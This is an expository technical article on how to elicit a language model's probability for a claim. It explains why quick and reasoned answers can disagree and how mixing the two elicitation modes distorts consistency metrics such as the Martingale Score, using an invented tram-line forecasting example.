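# Self-report versus judge-read belief elicitation in language models: why a quick answer and a reasoned answer can disagree

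## Ways to ask a language model how likely something is

Belief elicitation means getting a language model's probability for a claim, such as that an answer is right or that an event will happen. Researchers can take this probability from what the model writes or from the numbers it computes while writing. They can ask for it immediately, ask after the model has reasoned in writing, or give the reasoning to a second model and use that model's estimate. These methods can give different probabilities for the same question. A researcher who uses one method for an earlier estimate and another for a later one may mistake the difference between methods for a change in the model's belief, and report a bias in the model's reasoning that was caused by the switch in methods.

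### Tokens, traces and the reasoning switch

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In a figure in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" after the words "So long and thanks for". The program picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities. Each token therefore depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. Because the draw is usually random, the same question may get different replies.

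Many current models write out some working, called the trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use Claude, describes a model using the trace to restate the question, try approaches, abandon some of them and check intermediate results. The trace is generated text, like the answer. Because it comes first, the answer depends on it just as it depends on the question.

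Some models have a setting that controls the reasoning trace. *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for such settings, defines a thinking mode as a parameter that sets how many reasoning tokens the model may use before its final answer. In the simplest case, the setting is either on or off. The same model answers in both modes. Developers typically train it to write more or less text before answering, depending on a marker in the prompt.

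A model can still reason when its reasoning setting is off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models with both modes, on two mathematics tests and a science test. With reasoning off, the models left the space for the reasoning trace empty and then reasoned in the visible answer. A second model classified the outputs and found such reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of them. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the off setting in such models as a softened form of thinking. The sample prompt that Wang and colleagues print tells the model to reason step by step, so there would probably be less reasoning in the answers if the prompt demanded only a number. A researcher who wants an answer without reasoning still has to check the output as well as the setting.

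Users cannot turn off reasoning in several of the strongest commercial models. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models whose thinking is always on. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept the effort setting "none", although GPT-6.1 Terra still does. Outsiders also cannot see these models' raw reasoning traces. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI keeps the reasoning tokens hidden. Much of the research on belief elicitation therefore uses open models, whose traces experimenters can read, cut and replace.

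### Four sources of a probability

The running example, including its numbers, is invented. A researcher asks a model how likely it is that the new tram line in the town of Port Ansel will carry paying passengers by 30 June next year. When asked for a number immediately, the model gives 0.35. When it reasons first, its answers average 0.59 over many separately sampled reasoning traces.

| Source | How the researcher gets the number | What the number depends on |
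|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads the probability the model computes for "Yes" at the point where the answer should start | All the text before that point, including any trace |
| Snap report | Has the model state a probability at once, with no written reasoning before it | The question and the wording of the request |
| Reasoned report | Has the model state a probability after writing a trace | The question, the request and that particular trace |
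| Judge-read belief | Gives the model's text to a second model, the judge, which assigns the probability | The question, the text shown, the judge's instructions and the judge's own training |

A self-report is any probability that the model under test states itself, snap or reasoned.

Token probabilities bypass the model's own statement of how sure it is. Jurafsky and Martin show the idea with a sentence about liking Jackie Chan: the researcher asks for its sentiment and compares the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". An answer several tokens long needs a way to combine them. One common recipe, which *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) sets out, multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens in turn:

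$$\prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the question, *r* is any reasoning the model wrote first, and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the *t*-th of the answer's *L* tokens. Another method is to show the model a finished answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

Token probabilities depend heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each model's answer fixed and changing only the text before it. Their token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The answers averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. Much of that shift is unrelated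 to whether the answer is right. A token probability measures how expected a string of words is at one place in one text, so a correct answer in an unexpected phrasing or format can score low.

To get a snap report, the researcher asks the model directly how likely something is. The prompt in Kim and Kang's experiment requests only "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its own earlier answer, offers ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and instructs it in capitals to give no reasoning or explanation. The model still produces the reply token by token, so when it writes 0.35, it draws those characters from a distribution as it would any others.

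A reasoned report depends on the reasoning trace that precedes it, and the trace varies between samples. The same question therefore produces a range of reasoned reports, which is why the tram example gives an average. The trace is also the basic reason snap and reasoned reports can differ without any fault in the model.

Reports given before and after reasoning sometimes concern different events. Researchers often ask for a model's confidence in its own answer, and *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to report this confidence, defines it separately for each stage. Before reasoning, the number estimates P(*c* = 1 | *x*), the chance that the model will solve problem *x* when it tries. Afterwards, it estimates P(*c* = 1 | *x*, *z*, *ŷ*), the chance that the answer *ŷ*, which the model reached through trace *z*, is correct. A student might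 reasonably give 60 percent before an exam question and 95 percent after finishing it. In the tram question, both reports are forecasts of the same event, because whether the line opens on time does not depend on what the model writes.

A judge brings its own trained dispositions to the measurement, and researchers give it different tasks. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a question and another model's reasoning cut into steps. They had it give a probability after every step, using its own assessment as an independent observer. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave their reader model only the trace of DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model, and had it predict the answer and the confidence that DeepSeek would state. He and colleagues' number is therefore what a reader comes to think about the question, while Podolak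 and Verma's is closer to what the reader takes the writer to think. If the Port Ansel trace argued at length for an opening in May and the judge found the argument weak, the two methods would give different numbers for the same text.

### What "belief" means and why researchers want it

"Belief" here means only an expressed probability, whether the model states it or a judge infers it from the model's text. He et al. use the word this way and leave open whether language models hold beliefs as people do. Stricter definitions are hard to apply. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of how to detect knowing falsehoods, notes that one can seldom say in general whether a model believes something, so it uses working criteria. One of them counts a model as believing a claim if the model predicts a body of training text well and could not do so without having absorbed the claim.

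Forecasting is the clearest reason to want a probability from a language model. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected human predictions in 2024. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Bots also did well against tougher opponents. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference well within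 chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People will act on forecasts this good, and someone deciding whether to lease a shop beside the tram stop would have reason to choose differently at 0.35 than at 0.59.

Testing a model's honesty also requires an estimate of its belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the hearer to accept it. Honesty then depends on whether the statement matches the belief, and accuracy on whether the belief matches the truth, so a model can be honest and wrong. Suppose the Port Ansel model tells an investor that the line will probably open on time. This looks like a lie if we take the model's belief to be 0.35, but it is a fair summary if we take it to be 0.59.

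The third use is for questions with no answer key, such as those about future events or disputes that never get resolved. He and colleagues drew part of their material from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. Nobody can mark answers to such questions right or wrong, but a researcher can still test whether the probabilities a model gives are consistent with the rules of probability.

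### Scoring with the answers and without them

When the answers are known, we can check whether a forecaster is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if about 80 percent of the claims it rates 80 percent likely turn out to be true, and likewise at every other level.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. If the Port Ansel line opens on time, the snap report of 0.35 scores (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225, and a forecast of 0.59 scores (0.59 − 1)² = 0.1681. If the line is late, the snap report scores 0.35² = 0.1225, and the forecast of 0.59 scores 0.59² = 0.3481. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Researchers average over hundreds of questions because one question is little evidence of who forecasts better.

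To calculate expected calibration error, researchers sort predictions into bins by stated probability and find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of predictions that came true. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Finlay and colleagues point out that a model that gets 60 percent of questions right can do well on this measure by giving a probability of 60 percent every time, which doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be right.

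AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model's confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, halving every confidence from a well-calibrated model would leave its AUROC unchanged but make its calibration much worse.

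Without an answer key, researchers can turn to the martingale property, a rule about how a coherent reasoner's beliefs change over time. The reasoner's expected later belief equals its present belief:

E[later belief | present belief] = present belief

The E stands for an average over everything the reasoner might learn, weighted by how likely each possibility is, and the bar means "given". Suppose a forecaster gives the Port Ansel opening a probability of 0.35 and knows that a safety inspector reports tomorrow. She thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a favorable report, which would raise her forecast to 0.80, and a three-in-four chance of an unfavorable one, which would lower it to 0.20. Her expected forecast tomorrow is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35, the same as today's. If the sum were 0.59, she would have reason to raise her forecast before the report arrived. The property allows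 large changes in either direction and rules out only an average change that the reasoner could have predicted. It does not guarantee accuracy, since a badly informed forecaster can satisfy it.

He and colleagues apply the rule to language models by treating written reasoning as the process that changes the belief. They take the earlier belief from the start of the output and the later one from the end, then run a regression over many questions to test whether the earlier belief predicts the change. They call the slope of this regression the Martingale Score. Applying the rule alone to Port Ansel, with the snap report as the present belief and the reasoned reports as the later one, gives an expected rise of 0.24, whereas a coherent reasoner would have an expected change of zero. This counts against the model only if the snap report and the reasoned reports measure the same belief on the same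 scale.

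## Why a quick answer and a reasoned answer need not match

The Port Ansel model gave 0.35 when it answered immediately and 0.59 on average after reasoning. Whether that rise of 0.24 is a fault depends on how the model produces each number and whether anything should make the two agree.

### The mode gap

Let *x* be the question. When the prompt demands an immediate answer, the model has some probability of writing each possible number *v*. The snap report is the probability-weighted average of these numbers:

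$$S(x) = \sum_{v} v \, P(v \mid x, \text{answer now})$$

A model that always writes 0.35 has a snap report of 0.35, and so does one that writes 0.30 half the time and 0.40 the other half.

In the reasoning mode, the model first writes a trace *z* and then a number. If *r*(*x*, *z*) is the average number it reports after that trace, the average reasoned report is

$$R(x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x, \text{reason first}) \; r(x, z)$$

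and the mode gap is the difference between the two:

$$G(x) = R(x) - S(x)$$

A positive gap means reasoning tends to raise the probability. A real model could write a vast number of traces, so the example sorts them into three groups.

| What the trace dwells on | Probability of such a trace | Report after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The track is finished and test trams are running | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
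| Projects like this one usually run a few months late | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Safety approval has barely started | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The products sum to 0.59, and subtracting the snap report of 0.35 gives a mode gap of 0.24. No single trace leads to a report of 0.59. A researcher who sampled only one trace would find a difference of +0.55, +0.05 or −0.25 from the snap report. The most probable trace leads to 0.9, so it is also a poor estimate of the average. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), which concerns ways of sampling from reasoning models, treats traces as a hidden computation to sum over, because many different derivations can support the same answer.

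Estimating the gap therefore takes repeated sampling. The reports in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the average of eight sampled reports has a standard error of about 0.12, half the size of the gap. Measuring a gap of 0.05 with the same relative precision would take about 170 reports.

### Why nothing forces the two numbers to agree

The model produces a snap report after the question and an instruction to answer now, and a reasoned report after a reasoning trace as well. It never compares the two reports or adjusts one to fit the other.

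*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which develops a training method, defines the probability of an answer as a sum over traces, like *R*(*x*) above, and distinguishes it from the "non-thinking probability", which the model assigns to the answer without any trace. The training objective is to raise the first probability for correct answers. The non-thinking probability is not in the objective, so it changes only because both modes use the same weights. A developer may also train the quick mode separately, on other examples and with other rewards. Either kind of training could make the two probabilities diverge, and there is no general reason to expect either one to be higher.

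Within the reasoning mode, by contrast, the expected final report at the start always equals the average of the expected final reports after each possible opening, weighted by probability. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's answer distribution partway through a trace as the average over all possible continuations. The definition covers final answers, but the same arithmetic works for reported probabilities. Suppose the first group of traces in the table opens with the finished track, while the second and third both open with a sentence about delays. The expected final report is 0.9 after the track opening and (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.28 after the delay opening. Each opening has a probability of 0.5, so the average is 0.59, the same as before the model wrote anything.

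That equality follows from how random draws work, so it holds for any model, however badly it reasons. If a researcher measured the earlier belief by sampling many completions and averaging their final reports, even a model that always rationalized its first guess would pass the martingale test, apart from sampling error. A model can fail the test only if the researcher measures the earlier belief another way, such as with a quick self-report, a judge, or a question put to the model partway through its reasoning.

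A change of position in the text can be enough to shift a model's probabilities. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, write a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Although the model received no new information between answers, its average probabilities for the options drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. The drift shrank when the researchers added a few separately sampled answers to the prompt or fine-tuned the model with a penalty for drift. Training can thus make a model's probabilities more consistent, although Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

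Some models come close to agreement on a related test without any such penalty. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven recent models short sets of records, such as a news source's track record, and asked for the probability of a claim. In separate calls, it asked for the probabilities needed to calculate that answer. Suppose a model thinks the source is careful with probability 0.7, and gives the claim 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. These imply 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, so a direct answer of 0.70 would be inconsistent. The average mismatch ranged from 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average.

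Potash let the models reason in every call, so these results don't directly test quick answers. In every model, larger mismatches between the direct answer and the calculation from the pieces went with larger errors against the true probability. When the mismatch was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was usually the worse of the two, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the calculation had the larger average error. A gap between a quick answer and a reasoned one calls for the same caution, since it can reveal an error without showing which answer is closer to the truth.

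### Three reasoners

Comparing the model with two reasoners who follow the rules of probability helps show what the gap should be. Both reasoners have the same information about Port Ansel as the model.

| Reasoner | Snap report | Reports after the three kinds of trace | Average reasoned report | Mode gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with unlimited computation | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
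| Coherent, with limited computation | 0.59 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.59 | 0 |
| The language model in the example | 0.35 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

The ideal reasoner has already drawn every conclusion that its information supports. Writing out an argument gives it nothing new, so it reports the same number whether it answers immediately or after any reasoning trace. It is still uncertain about the tram line because thinking cannot reveal next year's events. Its figure of 0.70 is invented, and differs from the 0.59 of the coherent reasoner with less computing power because that reasoner can be wrong.

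The coherent reasoner with limited computation can't work everything out in advance. Thinking may bring up a fact she had overlooked, so the reports she gives after thinking vary. But if she has a good sense of how her thinking tends to go, she can allow for that in her snap report, which is then 0.59. This is the right number because it averages over the ways her thinking might turn out, even though she expects to end up at 0.9 half the time and never at 0.59.

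A trader can profit on average from a reasoner whose quick answer differs from its average reasoned answer. Suppose each reasoner will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if the line opens on time, priced at the probability it currently reports. The trader buys 100 tickets from the language model at 35 cents, waits for it to reason, and sells them back at an average of 59 cents. This makes an average of $24 a round, and the trader doesn't need to know anything about trams. The trader loses $25 in the one round in five when the model ends at 0.1, but repeating the trade over many similar questions makes a profit very likely. Against the coherent reasoner, the same trader gains $31, loses $19 or loses $49, for an average of zero.

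Ordinary training doesn't expose a language model to such a trader. A model could learn to give quick reports that match its average reasoned report if trained to do so, or it could come close by accident. Some developers want this general kind of agreement. According to Potash, the training objective of LawZero's Scientist AI, a proposed system that would predict without pursuing goals, penalizes inconsistent probabilities. In a model without such an objective, the size of the gap has to be measured experimentally.

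### Thinking as evidence

The case for the second reasoner assumes that thinking can provide evidence. This is not obvious, because the usual account of rational belief change concerns observations, and a model that reasons without a search tool receives no new observations about Port Ansel.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, using the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because a coin toss decided its input and we didn't see the result. This uncertainty is empirical, and we have to look at the coin to resolve it, because thinking won't help. We might also be unsure because we haven't worked out what the program does, for example if it calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. This uncertainty is logical, and thinking does help. The paper observes that most practical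 questions involve both kinds.

The tram question is one of these. Suppose the model learned in training that the operator applied for its safety certificate on 1 April and that certificates take at least four months. Together, these facts rule out an opening by 30 June. A model that answers at once may fail to combine them, and a reasoning trace that does combine them can justify a large change in its report.

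Standard probability theory does not allow for learning through thought alone. It requires that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*, and a mathematical truth follows from everything, including 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of any true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never done the calculation. They trace recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Good later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thought alone. One of his main examples was chess, where a player's estimate of the chance of winning may change as she looks further ahead, although no piece has moved.

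The philosopher Ian Hacking addressed this problem in his 1967 paper "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" by fitting the theory to people, who don't know everything that follows from what they know. On Hacking's account, a possibility stays open for a person until she knows that it is false, so an implication constrains her probabilities only once she has recognized it. Our reasoner may therefore keep some probability on an opening by 30 June while she knows both facts about the certificate, but she must reduce that probability to zero once she sees that the facts rule out such an opening.

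Finishing a derivation is then much like reading the safety inspector's report. Beforehand, the reasoner considers several results possible, and afterwards only one. If she can assign probabilities to those results in advance, the rule about expected change applies to thinking as well as to observation. He et al. rely on this when they apply the rule to written reasoning.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved a version of the rule for a particular kind of limited reasoner, which they call a logical inductor. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day as it computes more. They read each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Roughly, the reasoner qualifies as a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer could run efficiently, and that risks only a limited sum, can make unlimited profits from its prices. One consequence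 is a theorem that they call "No Expected Net Update":

$$P_n(\varphi_n) \approx E_n\big[\,P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\,\big]$$

The left side is the inductor's probability for statement φ<sub>n</sub> on day *n*. The right side is the probability it expects, on day *n*, to hold on some later day *f*(*n*). The two sides grow arbitrarily close as *n* increases. Once the inductor has learned to predict that it will raise its probability tomorrow, it will already have done so today.

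One limit on what this proves about language models is that the result holds only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues say they have poor bounds on how fast the inductor reaches that behavior, and they call their algorithm impractical. A reasoner with finite time can depart from the rule and still be reasonable.

The second is that the theorem concerns what the inductor *expects* its later belief to be, whereas the mode gap uses the average of the reports that actually follow, which can differ. A reasoner might expect her thinking to leave her at 0.35 on average and be wrong. Her probabilities would then be consistent with each other, but she would have predicted her own reasoning poorly. Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors get better at this with experience. Over a long series of quantities whose true values the inductor can work out soon enough, its average error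 shrinks toward zero. A language model improves in this way only if its training includes feedback on how its own reasoning tends to come out.

A gap on one question is therefore weak evidence, but a gap in the same direction across hundreds of questions is much stronger. It means that either the model's probabilities conflict or its quick answers don't account for a consistent tendency in its reasoning. The trader in the example would profit in either case.

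### One event or two answers

All of this assumes that both reports concern the same event, as they do in the tram question. "How sure are you of your answer?" may not meet that assumption, because the answer can change. Suppose the question is when Port Ansel's old horse tram closed. The model immediately writes 1911 with a confidence of 0.3, then, after reasoning, writes 1914 with a confidence of 0.8. These are probabilities of different events, that 1911 is right and that 1914 is right, so the laws of probability don't require the average of the later number to equal the earlier one. The rise from 0.3 to 0.8 is therefore neither a mode gap nor a sign of bias. On hard arithmetic we would hope for such a rise, since a model that works through the sum should get it right more often and report higher confidence accordingly.

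A researcher can make the quick and reasoned modes comparable by asking about the same answer in both. For example, she could ask in each mode how likely it is that the horse tram closed in 1914. On a multiple-choice question, she can collect a probability for every option in both modes and compare them option by option.

Or she can change the earlier question and ask the model for the chance that its answer *after reasoning* will be right, which is how Finlay and colleagues define confidence before reasoning. The rule then applies again, because both reports concern the success of the same attempt, and the earlier number should equal the average of the later ones over many attempts. The student who went from 60 to 95 percent on an exam question is coherent if her other possible attempts would have left her less sure. If half of them ended at 95 percent and half at 25 percent, the average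 would be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.60.

The wording of the prompt determines which of these quantities a researcher measures, and it is easy to measure the wrong one. A prompt that asks for "your confidence" before the model has written any answer could refer to the answer it would give now or the one it would reach after reasoning. If the model takes it the first way and the researcher the second, the researcher will compute a gap between two different quantities.

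### Does a gap show that the model has no belief?

A skeptic might argue that any mode gap proves the model has no belief about the tram line, because someone who really believes something will give about the same probability however you ask. If the number moves from 0.35 to 0.59 when the instructions change, the skeptic would say that the instructions are producing it and there is no underlying opinion to measure.

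A single mismatch between a quick answer and a reasoned one doesn't show that a model lacks beliefs. The coherent reasoner has beliefs, yet she moves from 0.59 to 0.9, 0.4 or 0.1 every time she thinks. The skeptic would need to find a gap that remains after averaging over many reasoning traces.

People also fail to use what they know when they answer quickly. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who overlooks that his move leads to an easy checkmate, even though he knows the rules and can see the board. Schwarz describes the player's problem as one of access rather than ignorance. The player's verdict at a glance would differ from his verdict after a minute's thought, perhaps in a predictable direction, but it would be strange to conclude that he had no beliefs about the position.

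*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) represents one state of mind by a family of credence functions rather than a single one, with each function assigning probabilities under a particular condition of choice. If we apply this to the model, 0.35 is its probability when it answers immediately and 0.59 is its probability when it answers after reasoning. Both can be genuine beliefs, in the limited sense of "belief" that researchers use for expressed probabilities.

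A problem with this reply is that if every way of asking can have its own probabilities, no gap between them, however large, could count against the claim that the model has beliefs. Elga and Rayo avoid this by requiring a kind of local coherence, which guarantees that obvious logical information becomes available as the agent's attention shifts. Philosophers still disagree about whether fragmentation can account for logical ignorance, but researchers can test a similar requirement by checking each mode on its own. Suppose that, when answering at once, the model gives 0.35 for an opening by 30 June, 0.65 for no opening by then, and something below 0.35 for an opening by 31 May. These quick reports are coherent. If it instead gave 0.35 both for an opening by 30 June and for no opening by then, there would be little reason to attribute beliefs to the model in that mode, whatever its reasoned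 reports were.

Whether a model has a single, settled opinion may also be a matter of degree. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out criteria for deciding whether something inside a network represents belief, including coherence and uniformity (roughly, whether the same representation works across different subjects). According to the paper, both are matters of degree, and actual models probably fall between the extremes. The same seems true of reported probabilities. A mode gap of 0.02 with sensible reports in each mode is a small departure from what we'd expect of a single, settled opinion, and a gap of 0.24 is a large one.

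Part of the objection still holds. The quick and reasoned answers differ by 0.24, so we can't call any single number the model's belief about Port Ansel. If we say the model thinks the line has a 35 percent chance, we should add that it answered without reasoning.

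## How mixing the two answers distorts consistency tests

A researcher who wants to know whether reasoning biases a model needs to measure the model's belief before and after it reasons. The easiest way to measure the earlier belief is to use a snap report. For the Port Ansel model, this produces a measured change of 0.24 whether or not the model's view of the tram line changed. Consistency metrics turn such changes into scores, and the size of the resulting error depends on how the metric combines its inputs. For most metrics, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate it.

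### The Martingale Score

The regression that He and colleagues run is a straight line:

$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{earlier}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, b_{\text{earlier}} + \text{error}$$

They fit it by ordinary least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the data points. The Martingale Score *M* is the slope β₁. If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the change on question *i* and a bar marks an average over questions,

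$$M = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta})(b_{\text{earlier},i} - \bar{b}_{\text{earlier}})}{\sum_i (b_{\text{earlier},i} - \bar{b}_{\text{earlier}})^2}$$

*M* is the covariance of the change in belief with the earlier belief, divided by the variance of the earlier belief. Suppose a model's belief goes from 0.30 to 0.25 on one question, stays at 0.50 on another, and goes from 0.70 to 0.75 on a third. The earlier beliefs differ from their average by −0.20, 0 and +0.20, and the changes are −0.05, 0 and +0.05. The numerator is 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02 and the denominator is 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08, so *M* is +0.25. In this example, when the earlier belief is 0.10 higher, the change is 0.025 higher.

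He et al. call a positive slope entrenchment, because high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. With a negative slope, high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, which later work calls over-reaction. These names fit best when the fitted line crosses zero near a belief of 0.5. For example, if three beliefs went from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, the slope would be +0.5 although no belief had moved further from the middle. The slope reflects only differences between questions, not the intercept β₀, so it helps to look at both.

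If the martingale property holds, the average change in belief is zero at every level of earlier belief, and He and colleagues prove that the expected slope is also zero. The proof concerns the beliefs that go into the regression, so if the earlier and later numbers come from different ways of asking, the slope can differ from zero even when the model's belief hasn't changed.

### Beliefs that never change

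Let *b* be the model's belief about a question, which we identify with its average reasoned report, and suppose that it never changes. The later reading is then *b* itself. The earlier reading is a snap report, which we model as

$$s = c\,b + e$$

The scale of the quick answers is *c*. Quick answers lie closer together than the beliefs behind them when *c* is below 1, and further apart when *c* is above 1. The term *e* is random noise with mean zero, independent of *b*. Let *V* be the variance of *b* across questions and *N* the variance of the noise. The slope follows in three steps.

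1. The change is *b* − *s*, so *M* = Cov(*b* − *s*, *s*) / Var(*s*) = Cov(*b*, *s*) / Var(*s*) − 1.
2. The noise is unrelated to *b*, so Cov(*b*, *s*) = *cV*.
3. For the same reason, Var(*s*) = *c*²*V* + *N*.

Putting these together,

$$M = \frac{cV}{c^2V + N} - 1$$

Nothing changed, so the correct value is zero. The table shows what the formula gives when beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions (*V* = 0.04). Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes *N* = 0.01.

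| Quick answers | *cV* | *c*²*V* + *N* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too close together (*c* = 0.8), no noise | 0.0320 | 0.0256 | +0.25 |
| Too far apart (*c* = 1.25), no noise | 0.0500 | 0.0625 | −0.20 |
| Right scale (*c* = 1), noise of 0.1 | 0.0400 | 0.0500 | −0.20 |
| Too close together (*c* = 0.8), noise of 0.1 | 0.0320 | 0.0356 | −0.10 |

The first row shows false entrenchment. A model that believes 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 but gives quick answers of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 produces the three changes in the example above and scores +0.25. Those quick answers are 0.8 times the belief plus 0.10, and the constant doesn't affect the slope. In the second row, quick answers are more extreme than the beliefs behind them, so the model appears to move back toward less extreme values when it reasons, and a researcher would conclude that it over-reacts.

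Noise also produces a negative slope, but through regression to the mean. When a snap report is high partly by chance, the later reading tends to be lower, and when it is low partly by chance, the later reading tends to be higher. In the last row, this effect outweighs the compression, which alone would have given a slope of +0.25.

The two errors can also cancel. With *c* = 0.8 and noise of 0.08, both *cV* and *c*²*V* + *N* equal 0.032, so the score is zero. The model would pass the test even though its quick and reasoned answers would disagree on nearly every question.

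A larger sample does not remove these distortions, because the estimate converges to the wrong value. With enough questions, the +0.25 in the first row becomes highly significant. Even quick answers that are 4 percent too close together give 1/0.96 − 1 = +0.042. That is slightly more than the average of 0.037 that He and colleagues found for step-by-step reasoning on forecasting questions, where a single judge model read both beliefs.

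Suppose now that reasoning does entrench the model, with a true slope of *m*. The same steps give

$$M = \frac{c(1+m)V}{c^2V + N} - 1$$

and without noise this is (1 + *m*)/*c* − 1. A model with no entrenchment and *c* = 0.8 scores +0.25, and so does a model with accurate quick answers and a true slope of 0.25. The data from the two models would look the same. A researcher who has only snap reports before reasoning and reasoned reports after it therefore cannot tell which model she has, and no statistical correction will help. She needs another reading, taken in the same mode as one of those she already has.

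### Reading both beliefs the same way

If both readings are snap reports, the earlier is *cb* + *e*₁ and the later is *cb* + *e*₂, with separate noise in each. The covariance between them is *c*²*V*, so

$$M = \frac{c^2V}{c^2V + N} - 1 = -\frac{N}{c^2V + N}$$

Without noise the score is zero for any scale, which removes the false results in the first two rows of the table. If reasoning changed the beliefs by a slope of *m*, the noiseless score would correctly be *m*. Noise still causes an error. With noise of 0.1, the score is −0.20 at *c* = 1, as before. At *c* = 0.8 it is −0.01/0.0356 = −0.28, compared with −0.10 from mixed readings, where the compression offset part of the noise error.

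Using reasoned reports for both readings does not avoid the problem either, because if the earlier belief is an average of several sampled reports, its sampling error still pushes the slope below zero. The tram question's reports have a variance of about 0.107. If every question were as variable and the researcher averaged eight reports for each earlier belief, *N* would be about 0.0134, and the score would be −0.0134/0.0534 = −0.25. Bringing the score within 0.03 of zero would take about 86 reports per question.

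Researchers can correct for noise if they have more readings. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, derive the same noise error for readings on the right scale, and point out that it would make a perfectly rational agent look as if it over-reacts. Their remedy uses the belief from one step further back:

$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\text{Cov}(b_{t+1} - b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}$$

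The noise in the reading at step *t* − 1 doesn't affect the change from *t* to *t* + 1, so it can't create a false link between the two. In a test on a simulated agent that follows Bayes' rule exactly, with random noise added to its beliefs over 300 runs, the uncorrected score averaged −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the noise formula predicts. The corrected score was +0.002, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

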